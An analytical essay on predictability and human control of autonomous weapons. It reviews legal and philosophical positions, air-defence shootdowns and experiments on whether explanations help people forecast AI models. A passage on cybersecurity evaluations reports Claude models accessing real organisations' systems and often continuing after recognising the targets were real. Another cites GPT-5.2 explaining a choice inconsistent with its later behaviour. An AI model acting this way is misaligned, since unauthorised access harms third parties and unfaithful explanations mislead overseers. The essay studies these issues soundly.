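Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, ask what people can foresee when they deploy a system. This is separate from whether an outcome follows logically from how the system works. Even a full explanation of a strike after the fact does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

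In the Article 36 podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) also give priority to the user's forecast, because the user makes the legal judgement. But the user depends on what other people know. Suppose an engineer knows that a missile homes in on the strongest radio source, and an intelligence officer knows that an airport has just switched on a new radar. Neither can predict the strike alone, and their knowledge does not help the commander until somebody combines it. Article 36 says that understanding of the aim, the technology and the surroundings must "coalesce" at some point, so that a person can make an informed judgement.

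Moyes thinks users should be able to say beforehand which external conditions will trigger a weapon, though they don't need to read its code, any more than people on a video call need to understand the software that connects them. Users can't say this beforehand if the weapon can change its target profile after launch. Moyes thinks some machine-learning systems might also fall short, if all anyone can say about such a system is that it attacks things that look like tanks.

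This requires predictions about particular cases. A commander can use an error rate to estimate how often the weapon will make a mistake, but needs to know the trigger conditions to judge whether the combine harvester in the next field is in danger. The requirement doesn't cover every accident. If a mechanical fault sends the weapon astray, Moyes would seek accountability from the manufacturer, because the user expected in good faith that the weapon would work.

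Spazian and colleagues warn that requiring people to understand and anticipate autonomous weapons may give them a heavier burden of responsibility than they have with conventional ones. The extra burden seems reasonable, because someone who launches an autonomous weapon relies on a forecast of what it will attack instead of choosing the target, as a soldier aiming a gun does.

The enemy, on the other hand, should find the weapon hard to predict. A radar crew that knows how an anti-radiation missile works can switch off its radar, or set up a stronger transmitter as a decoy, perhaps in a village. An army can consistently want a weapon to be predictable to its own commanders but not to the enemy, because predictability depends on what a person knows. The commanders know the target profile, the search area and the launch time, which the enemy usually doesn't.

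Designers can also add randomness where it does no harm. If a munition chooses its search path at random from several that testers have approved, the enemy can't time its movements to avoid the sweeps. The commander doesn't know which path it will take either, but knows that none of the approved paths crosses the town.

This advantage may not last, since an enemy who captures a munition can test it, and a rule simple enough for a commander to learn is simple for the enemy too. Secrecy also conflicts with outside scrutiny. Bode and Watts want states to publish more about the quality of human control over loitering munitions and about how they train operators. An army could probably publish much of that without revealing its target profiles. The conflict is harder to avoid when civilians would be safer if they could predict the weapon themselves, because enemy soldiers can also use public warnings,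 such as signs around a minefield.

### Which uncertainty is permissible

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable. Everything else is predictable to some degree, which could in theory be stated as a probability. A requirement of predictability must therefore specify how much uncertainty it allows, and about what.

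In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, a 2021 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi proposed to define meaningful human control by stating what people may be uncertain about and within what bounds. Miracchi argued that such control can't require total information, infallibility or the ability to abort an attack at every moment. The talk cited Horowitz and Scharre's example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot still has meaningful control, despite relying entirely on sensors and computers.

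Amoroso and Tamburrini instead specify the form of control. By default they would allow weapons only low levels of autonomy, with exceptions on a list that states have agreed on. Miracchi prefers general criteria because they apply to ordinary weapons too and should remain useful as technology changes.

The questions to ask would depend on how the weapon works. If it suggests targets and a person chooses among them, Miracchi would ask which errors it tends to make in its suggestions, by analogy with racial bias in face recognition. If it completes an attack by itself, the question is whether something is likely enough to go wrong during the attack that a person must be able to intervene. The answer may differ for a gun that shoots down incoming shells, because it poses little risk to people.

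People using a fully autonomous weapon can decide on targets only by description (*de dicto*), not as particular things (*de re*). The commander who fired the BONUS shell, for example, knew the target profile and the circle but not which tank the shell would hit.

Knowledge by description is enough for the duty of distinction if everything that fits the description is a lawful target. Proportionality requires more, because a tank that fits the description may be in an empty field or outside a clinic. A commander who can't justify every strike that the description allows can narrow the description, for example to tanks in the northern field before dawn. That may be much easier than predicting which tank the weapon will strike.

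Miracchi asks whether not knowing the particular target is a problem in itself, and expects people with different values to disagree. The talk quotes Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who object that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point. Better prediction wouldn't answer their objection, which is about how the machine treats the person it kills.

Miracchi hopes that states can agree to eliminate impermissible uncertainty without all adopting Western views about what counts as impermissible. Such an agreement wouldn't commit them to much until it specified which uncertainty to eliminate. But the proposal does help negotiators move from asking whether a weapon is predictable, which has no clear answer, to questions that could have one, such as how sure a commander must be that no bus will enter the area. Taddeo and colleagues suggest setting the bounds by adapting the principle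 that people should keep risks as low as reasonably practical. They would accept less risk where a system supports decisions with a greater impact.

People can also know about failures only by description. Spazian and colleagues point out that all autonomous systems fail, so a user can expect some harm without knowing when or how it will happen. They call this the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a specific fault they could not have anticipated, even though they knew some fault would occur. Miracchi's approach suggests a partial solution, which is to allow uncertainty about which fault will occur if physical limits would contain the damage, as with the drone over the open sea.

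### Three missions with invented numbers

Limiting uncertainty is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a loitering munition meets civilian vehicles at random, at an average rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The chance that it meets at least one is 1 − e^(−0.02 × area × hours).

Before each mission, the commander estimates the probability that the munition will meet a civilian vehicle. Afterwards, an analyst scores the forecast by recording the outcome as 1 if the munition met one and 0 if it didn't, then squaring the difference between the outcome and the forecast. If the true chance is *p*, the best forecast is *p*, and its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). This error is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chances are even.

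| Mission | Area | Duration | Chance of meeting a civilian vehicle | Expected squared error | Average number met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 km² | 2 hours | 63% | 0.23 | 1 |
| B | 5 km² | half an hour | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 50 km² | 5 hours | 99% | 0.01 | 5 |

By this measure mission C is the most predictable, because the munition is almost certain to meet a civilian vehicle. It is also the most dangerous. If the commander cut the mission from five hours to one, it would be safer but less predictable, because the chance of meeting a civilian vehicle would fall to 63 per cent and the expected error would rise from 0.01 to 0.23.

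Article 36 says it "follows logically" that, in a given environment, a larger area and a longer duration reduce predictability. Whether they do depends on what is being predicted. They do reduce the predictability of the number of vehicles the munition will meet. In this model, the variance of that number, which is the expected squared error of the best forecast, equals its average, so the number is least predictable in mission C. The claim also holds for yes-or-no questions as long as the answer is probably no. If the munition attacks only one in 200 of the civilian vehicles it meets, mission C is both the most dangerous and the hardest to predict, because the chance of at least one such attack is about 0.5 per cent in mission A, 0.025 per cent in B and 2.5 per cent in C.

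One way to avoid the odd result is to measure how likely the outcome is to match the commander's intention. Article 36 describes predictability as a link between intention and outcome, and IEET also includes the intended result in its definition. If the commander intends to meet no civilian vehicles, the missions score 37, 95 and 1 per cent, which puts them in the right order. But "predictable" then means something close to "successful", and a commander who correctly foresees a disaster counts as having failed to predict it. Taddeo and colleagues separate predictability from success by applying "predictable" to correct and incorrect outcomes alike.

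It is clearer to set two separate requirements, a good forecast and a limit on the harm it predicts. With a limit of 10 per cent on the chance of meeting a civilian vehicle, only mission B could go ahead. A limit on uncertainty alone would allow mission C, because its commander is almost certain that the munition will meet one. The average number of civilian vehicles met matters too, because the chance of meeting at least one does not distinguish one encounter from five.

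In practice, the useful measures are those that make harm less likely. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper on weapon reviews, says reviewers should ask what else might fall within a target profile, and suggests that weapons with broader profiles may need tighter limits on area and time. To reduce the chance of harm in mission C to the 5 per cent of mission B, the commander would have to cut the area multiplied by the time to a hundredth of its original value, or reduce traffic by the same proportion by closing roads.

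The paper also covers whether a commander can deactivate the weapon after launch. Suppose the munition would attack every civilian vehicle it met, but an operator stops nine attacks out of ten. In mission C, the chance that it attacks at least one falls from 99 to 39 per cent, while the forecast's expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.24. The operator makes such an attack less likely but harder to predict, so an army that judged its missions only by forecast accuracy would conclude that the operator had made this one worse.

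## Whether understanding a system and limiting its use make it more predictable

Musco Eklund and Kwik hold that people can foresee a weapon's effects better if they understand the weapon and its surroundings, and limit its use. They drew these links mainly from other people's assertions. To test a link, researchers need to have people forecast what a system will do, with and without the relevant knowledge or limit, and compare the forecasts with what the system does. Several recent experiments do something like this for knowledge of AI models, though none involves weapons. The most useful evidence about knowledge of the surroundings comes from accidents.

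### Explanations of how a system decides

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers test whether explanations help people predict an AI model's output. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's answer to one question and an explanation of it, then predict its answer to an altered question. Counterfactual simulation is closer to a commander's task, because a commander has to apply what testers learned about a weapon to a place where they never tested it.

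Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. The volunteers then did the task again, this time with GPT-4's explanations of its original answers. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The gain in accuracy, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, could easily be due to chance.

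Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. But the reasons volunteers wrote down suggest when an explanation might help. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. However, some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. It is dangerous for a commander to become more confident without becoming more accurate, because he or she may stop looking for mistakes in the forecast.

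An explanation can also be wrong about the system. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such errors matter in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy lines on a graph and asked how an AI would classify each one. The "AI" was a simple rule that classified a line by whether one short stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. A heat map was meant to highlight that stretch. One group saw it in the right place, while for three other groups the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only part of the stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time.

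| Overlap between heat map and the stretch that mattered | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accurate explanations therefore led to better forecasts than poor ones, although the difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Every group had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether accurate explanations are better than none. With a perfect heat map, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but many of the others did little better than guessing. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, nobody got more than 15 right, yet 40 and 37 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

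This design gave the participants help that no commander could expect, because each heat map explained the same decision they had to predict. An army can't have an explanation of how its munition classified a truck that the munition hasn't yet detected.

The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A forecaster then predicted what the same model would decide about a similar case, usually one whose record differed in at most two details. Seeing the explanation raised the forecasters' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also express this as a share of the improvement that was possible:

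(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, would be 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent. The models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information about how each model decides.

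But for the ten models whose figures the researchers break down, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every forecaster. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would not.

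The forecasters in this study were AI models, and there is reason to doubt that people would gain as much from explanations. When Hong and Roth gave their task to two AI judges as well as to people, explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points, the stronger one's by about 15, and people's by two. The comparison is rough, because the AI judges could decline to guess and saw explanations from more models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that AI forecasters can bypass the explanations they receive, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the explanation was useful. Mayne and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing forecasts with and without explanations. Their results are good evidence that explanations contain predictive information, but not that a hurried officer could extract it.

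Some unpredictability would remain even if every explanation were perfect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs to the same input. If a model answers "yes" to a question on 80 per cent of runs, someone who understands it completely can still predict a single answer correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

### Forecasting from a record of failures

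Kwik's "technical awareness" covers how a weapon works as well as what it can and can't do. The philosopher Nathan Wood separates these in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), arguing that soldiers mainly need to know when a weapon will fail, and that explanations of why it fails are more useful to the engineers who design and repair it. Wood compares AI systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can learn to predict them without a full explanation of their behaviour. Explanations might even make soldiers less careful by creating the impression that mistakes are unlikely.

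This is an argument by analogy, but some experiments support it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted test questions into groups and looked for those where a language model often made mistakes. The resulting list shows where the model fails, but not why. People who learned failure patterns got better at anticipating when the model was likely to be wrong. However, the teaching didn't make people and the model more accurate when they worked together, so better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

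People can also learn failure patterns through practice. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which some novices trained with an AI's advice and others without it. Those who had trained with it were later better at telling when the AI's advice was correct, and they didn't simply defer to it more often.

The heat-map experiment allows a more direct comparison between forecasting and understanding. Of the 23 people who forecast well with a perfect heat map, 12 could name the rule afterwards, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Nearly half could predict the AI without being able to say what it was doing. Of the 14 people who named the rule, 12 forecast well, so in this group understanding the rule was almost always enough for good forecasts but wasn't necessary. Baer and colleagues caution that some participants may have grasped the pattern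 but struggled to put it into words.

Comparing AI to humans may help people predict what it will do, even if the analogy is loose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices of several AI models. For the larger models, those who believed that AI makes decisions much as humans do had errors about 8 per cent smaller. This is only a correlation, and the analogy would mislead people wherever the models differ from humans.

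Wood's worry about false assurance also has some support. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest also learned how it worked. The group taught how it worked understood it better, but their letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that greater understanding made them trust the assistant too much. They had expected the opposite, because earlier research suggested that people who understand a system can guide it better. In their pilot with eight people, those taught how the assistant worked had accepted proportionally fewer flawed suggestions. Because the pilot and the main study had opposite results, a sample of 48 should be treated with caution. The study also measured which errors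 people let through, not how well they predicted them.

A record of failures covers only the conditions that testers tried, but understanding how a system works can sometimes help predict its behaviour in others. Someone who knows that a missile homes in on the strongest radio source can predict what it will do near an airport, even if nobody has tested it near one. Understanding is therefore most valuable when conditions are new. However, nobody has such a simple rule for a system with an opaque classifier, and the systems whose behaviour in new conditions is most worrying are the hardest to understand.

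### What air-defence crews believed about their surroundings

Knowing a weapon's failure rate doesn't help much if the user is wrong about what is nearby. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines several cases in which air-defence crews shot down aircraft they didn't mean to attack.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. They told the captain that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. The captain didn't know that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and that the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The crew also took the airliner's silence as hostile, although its pilot was probably not listening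 to the channels they were using. Four minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire.

A Pentagon investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed. The missiles did what the crew expected, but the crew had misidentified the target. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft hadn't behaved like a fighter. This is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, though the ships differed in other ways, such as the Sides not having Aegis.

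The Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people, misread the situation for a different reason. According to an Iranian commander, headquarters had repeatedly warned them that cruise missiles were coming, and they mistook the airliner for one. They had about ten seconds to interpret the data and couldn't reach their superiors. Their Tor-M1 launcher doesn't seem to have given them a good view of other air traffic nearby. The Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298, also appears to have operated alone, without its usual command vehicle and large radar. Its crew probably thought they were firing at a military transport.

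The American Patriot crews who shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F-18 that April didn't know enough about their own system. The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and got no reply when it checked whether the aircraft was friendly. The army already knew that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, and training exercises had shown that the friend-or-foe check performed badly. But the army treated misclassification as a software fault it would soon fix, and didn't tell the crews. They had about a minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

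Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output with too little checking. It weakens the link between awareness and prediction, because people may have information that contradicts the machine and still not use it. Bode and Watts argue that supervision makes this worse, because people who spend hours watching a system that usually works lose track of the situation and then have seconds to recognise when it is wrong. Better training would help, but Bode and Watts doubt it would be enough.

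These cases show that people who misunderstand a system can make a confident and disastrous forecast, but they can't show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts selected failures. There is no count of crews who were just as badly informed but held fire, or of well-informed crews who made the same mistake. The Patriot crews might also have fired even if the army had warned them, since they would still have had only a minute to decide.

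People testing AI models made a similar mistake about the models' surroundings in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew that a misconfiguration had left the models connected, so both expected any attack to reach only invented targets. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised the company's July explanation that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thought that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. One model had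 stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. If the testers had known about the internet connection, they would have known that real systems were at risk, but not which models would stop.

### Limits on area, time, targets and learning

Limiting a system's use makes it more predictable because fewer things can make a forecast wrong. A munition that searches a smaller area for a shorter time meets fewer vehicles, as the three invented missions illustrated. A shorter flight also leaves less time for the surroundings to change after someone last observed them. Limits also reduce the possible combinations of weather, terrain and traffic, so testers can try a larger share of them in advance.

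This reasoning is strong, but none of the experiments above varied the area or duration of a system's use. A direct test wouldn't be difficult. An army could ask officers to predict what an unarmed munition would select as targets during a ten-minute flight and a two-hour flight over the same training range, then fly it and compare their errors for the two flights.

Hong and Roth provide some indirect evidence, because they used several kinds of follow-up question. Without explanations, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer 82 per cent of the time when the follow-up only changed a word of quantity, such as "all" to "some", but only 36 per cent of the time when it overturned an assumption in the original question. That 46-point gap is far larger than the two points that explanations added. If the same is true of weapons, keeping a system close to conditions that people have already seen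 would improve their forecasts more than explaining how it works. However, the follow-up questions differed in more than their distance from the original, and predicting a chatbot's answers is very different from predicting an attack.

Bode and Watts point out that armies already restrict what air-defence systems fire at, where and when, and conclude that such restrictions can fail. The restrictions failed to protect the three airliners in the air-defence cases because they didn't keep airliners and weapons apart. All three were in airspace open to civilian traffic. Ukraine's authorities had left their airspace open even though more than ten military aircraft had been shot down over the region in four weeks. This is a good reason to check what a limit excludes, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen limit would fail.

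Limits on targets are harder to set well. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types found worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the British inquiry listed those criteria among the causes of the Tornado's loss. Narrower criteria might have excluded the Tornado, but they would also have made the Patriot more likely to ignore a real missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from an unusual angle, and a missile that gets through can kill the people the system is supposed to protect.

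A strict enough limit makes almost any weapon predictable by preventing people from using it. After the Patriot accidents, the army required crews to get specific permission from the air force before firing. This presumably made another such accident less likely. But because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly, the rule also "took Patriot out of the fight", according to John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for many years.

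Switching off learning during use keeps test results up to date, but a fixed system can still be unpredictable because its surroundings can change and some models respond differently to identical inputs. The studies above don't compare forecasts for a system that keeps learning with forecasts for a fixed one. Such a comparison would show how quickly test results go out of date, which would help an army decide whether it could allow some learning between frequent retests.

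### Which links have evidence

The best-supported finding is that knowing where a system fails helps people predict when it will fail. Experiments with people show this directly, although they used medical images and text, not weapons. There is weaker evidence that understanding how a system works helps people predict its behavior. Accurate explanations are better than inaccurate ones, and AI forecasters benefit from them, but when people were given a real model's explanations, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

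The accidents support the claim that understanding a system's surroundings makes it more predictable, mainly as examples of what happens without that understanding. The case for limiting use rests mostly on argument, but part of that argument needs little testing, since a weapon can't hit something it never encounters. Studies still need to test how much a given limit improves a commander's forecast.

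The causal claim behind the goal view is therefore plausible but needs revision. Kwik treats a deployer's awareness as a matter of degree and expects more of it to permit better prediction. The experiments suggest that the kind of awareness matters more than the amount. A commander with an hour to prepare would probably forecast better after studying a list of the munition's known mistakes and a recent picture of the area than after a lecture on how its classifier works.

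## Whether control needs predictability, and whether predictability is enough

A commander who has studied a munition's known mistakes still can't foresee everything it will do, but the munition isn't necessarily out of control. A driving instructor doesn't know whether a beginner will stop at the next junction, but keeps control by watching and pressing a second brake pedal if the car doesn't slow down.

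### Watching and stopping

An operator who can see and stop each attack is in much the same position as the instructor. The operator doesn't need to know in advance which vehicle the munition will choose, because a screen shows the choice before the strike. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries had supervised defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by 2015.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), published by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposed three kinds of control: over the weapon's settings, over its environment, and through supervision. These would "reduce or compensate for" unpredictability. Closing a road to traffic, for example, reduces unpredictability, while having an operator who can abort an attack mostly compensates for it.

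The instructor does have to predict that the pedal will work and that the learner won't do anything dangerous faster than the instructor can react. Similarly, the operator has to know that the munition will show its target in time and abort when ordered. If it sometimes failed to abort for reasons nobody understood, watching it would achieve nothing. Live supervision therefore requires people to predict how a system will respond when they intervene, but not what it will do next. That response is a much smaller thing to predict, and testers can check it directly.

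One operator can supervise fewer munitions than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each munition picks a target once an hour on average, at random times, and that the operator needs two minutes to check it. If another munition picks a target during those two minutes, its attack goes ahead unchecked. With *n* munitions, the share of attacks that nobody checks is *n* ÷ (*n* + 30). That share is a quarter for ten munitions, even though the operator spends only a quarter of the time checking targets, and half for thirty. To decide how many munitions one person can supervise, an army has to predict how often they will find targets, and whether they will all find them at once, for example when a column of lorries comes into view.

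Time is a problem even with a single weapon. ICRAC, a committee of scholars who study robotic weapons, describes in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* how people behave when they have only moments to veto an attack. They suppress doubt, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe and fail to notice when evidence is missing. The committee gives the Patriot shootdowns as its example. It also objects that a veto undermines humanitarian law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians.

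People cannot communicate with some weapons at all, and any communication link can fail. iPRAW wants designers to build in failure modes that halt the use of force immediately. A munition that stops whenever it loses contact is safer than one that continues, but only if people can rely on it to stop.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armies may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. That could work for a loitering munition, but not for a gun that has seconds to shoot down a missile. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes that people think through a system's use beforehand, by watching simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, such as an uncrewed submarine on a long patrol. They would then write an "advance control directive", similar to the documents in which patients say which treatments they want if they become unable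 to decide. People would thus rely on a forecast instead of supervising the system, and the proposal leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for that.

### How much control a weapon needs

On Musco Eklund's reading, iPRAW treats predictability as a factor that determines how much control is enough, not as an element of control or the goal of the other elements. Similarly, a nurse checks an unstable patient every few minutes and a stable one every few hours, but the patient's condition isn't part of the monitoring.

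In a 2019 statement to the UN talks, iPRAW called predictability "a technical feature" of a system. It added that limits on time and space, which it calls "boxed autonomy", may help a commander mitigate problems inside the box without making the system itself more predictable. This is compatible with Kwik's view that such limits permit prediction, because iPRAW means the predictability of the weapon's own behaviour, while Kwik means that of its effects.

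Predictability can't be the only thing that determines how much control is enough. iPRAW compares two weapons that both select and attack targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions. The other also fires back at the place they came from. Good design and continued supervision could be enough for the interception. But even if the second weapon follows its rule just as predictably as the first, somebody has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before it fires back, because the enemy may have put the launcher next to a hospital.

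Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that such a scheme could consist of if-then rules. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part would state what kind of shared control the law requires. A weapon's predictability would fit in the "if" part, alongside the other facts that make a mission more or less dangerous.

The nurse comparison fails for the least predictable weapons. A nurse can sit with a very unstable patient all night, but an army can't supervise a weapon more closely if it has no link to the weapon. It can only tighten the limits, and if no available limit would contain the weapon, the army has to leave it unused. So even on iPRAW's view, a weapon out of contact needs some minimum predictability, at least in how far its effects can reach.

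Even a very predictable weapon needs some control. iPRAW still wants the operator to understand what is happening during the operation, because civilians may walk into the area and combatants may surrender or be wounded. The weapon may also malfunction, or an enemy may hack it.

### The dispute over linked control

These changes after launch are the best argument that control always requires a live link. A forecast can allow for the possibility that someone will surrender, but only someone who is watching can see that a particular soldier has just raised his hands and act on it. ICRAC took a strong version of this position in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre report that it required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to unexpected changes, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

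Horowitz and Scharre reply that being unable to stop a projectile after launch, as with a thrown rock, was normal until modern technology made it possible to redirect some projectiles. They argue that a definition that excludes slings and catapults can't explain what is new about autonomous weapons. The law doesn't settle the matter either. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that humanitarian law barely mentions any particular means of controlling weapons, so lawyers have to infer the limits on autonomy from its general principles.

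Kwik describes both camps in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* without choosing between them. The opponents of a strict legal requirement include Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven and iPRAW, although iPRAW's statement asks for options to intervene. The ICRC is among the requirement's supporters. Kwik cites the lawyer Alan Schuller for both positions, which suggests the camps are less distinct than they look.

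The rock is a good counterexample to the word "always", but it proves less than Horowitz and Scharre need. Someone who throws a rock can see the target, and the rock lands within a couple of seconds. Horowitz and Scharre themselves say that soldiers control "fire and forget" missiles because trained operators clearly understand the missiles' limitations and how they will function in certain environments. So the soldiers can do without a link because they can make a good forecast. Even a forecast that is good for the first two seconds may be useless two hours later.

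That suggests a rule both sides could agree on. A weapon needs a live link if its surroundings could change enough between launch and attack to make the forecast unreliable. The BONUS shell would not need one, because it searches a small area for a short time, but a munition that circles over a town all afternoon would. The rule would be harder to apply to cases in between, and an army would have an incentive to overestimate how long its forecasts stay reliable.

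Welsh (2019) presents two partial drafts of a treaty protocol that draw the line very differently. The first requires a human between selecting a target and attacking it, which would exclude autonomous weapons altogether. The second, based on Dutch policy, puts the human in a "wider loop" that includes defining the classes of target. Neither line depends directly on how long the weapon stays active.

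### Control before launch

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes the most detailed case that a weapon can be under control when nobody can reach it. Wood calls a requirement of direct control over each attack a "ban in disguise", because no fully autonomous weapon could meet it. Such a requirement would also exclude some existing anti-missile systems. Wood thinks the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, is what matters, not the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

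People can set some of these rules through the hardware. A weapon with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. They can set others by choosing sensors. An anti-tank weapon might use radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. Requiring all three to agree would help rule out mistakes, but tanks on soft ground may cause little vibration, so the deployer might switch the vibration sensor off there. If bulldozers, which are also loud and heavy, are nearby, the deployer might add a camera or wait until night.

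Wood then argues that being unable to predict an outcome doesn't remove control. A person who fires a gun blindly into the air can't predict where the bullets will land, but still controls the gun and is using it criminally. Nobody can predict exactly how a grenade's fragments will scatter, yet the soldier who throws it controls where and when it goes off. Wood says that if an autonomous weapon is too unpredictable, the likely problem is a breach of the duty of distinction.

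This argument separates control over a weapon from control over its effects. The distinction makes sense, but it leaves "meaningful human control" meaning much less than its inventors intended. If a person firing blindly into the air has such control, knowing that a weapon is under control doesn't help people in the street judge whether they are safe. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks. On Wood's account, the commander needs a forecast just as much as before, but to comply with humanitarian law rather than to have control.

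Wood also keeps some predictability in the definition. To have control, the person who launches a weapon must know it well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about", and know how to set limits that narrow them. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, because people must have ultimate control over the program. The person firing into the air knows roughly how far a bullet can travel, and the soldier knows roughly how far the fragments will fly. These cases therefore prove that control doesn't require predicting the particular outcome, but not that someone could control a weapon without any idea of the range of outcomes.

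Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that can do this, the weapon is "will-extending", because each strike carries out the soldier's decision. Software that recommends targets can't fire anything, but it is often "will-offloading", because people tend to trust it more than their own judgment. Someone who approves whatever it recommends doesn't control the strikes, even though none happens without their approval.

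This usefully corrects the idea that a human in the loop must have more control than one outside it. But the difference depends as much on how people use a system as on what kind of system it is. Wood accepts that good design and training can stop people from deferring to targeting software. Conversely, a hurried commander who launches an autonomous weapon with whatever settings the last unit left in it may have little control over it.

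A more serious objection concerns the time between the decision and the strike. Suppose the crew of one vehicle in that grid square surrender an hour after launch, and the weapon attacks them anyway. It has done what the soldier wanted at launch, but not what the soldier would want now. This may be the best reason for Grounded Curiosity's claim that earlier human input "cannot substitute" for control in use. Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. They can, but much less can change in a second than in an hour. Wood accepts that people will probably need to take more precautions as the distance and time between launch and impact grow. Limits set beforehand can be enough for a short mission in a well-observed area, but for a long mission they may have to be so tight that a communications link would be easier.

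### Whether human approval can make a weapon less lawful

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) is mainly about the weapons that Wood excludes. Hua, a lawyer, accepts that nobody can fully predict or explain a weapon that keeps learning, but argues that it might still obey the law better without human approval. Hua starts from the duty to take constant care, which exists to spare civilians, and reasons that if a person's approval would lead to more civilian deaths, the duty can't require that approval and may even forbid it.

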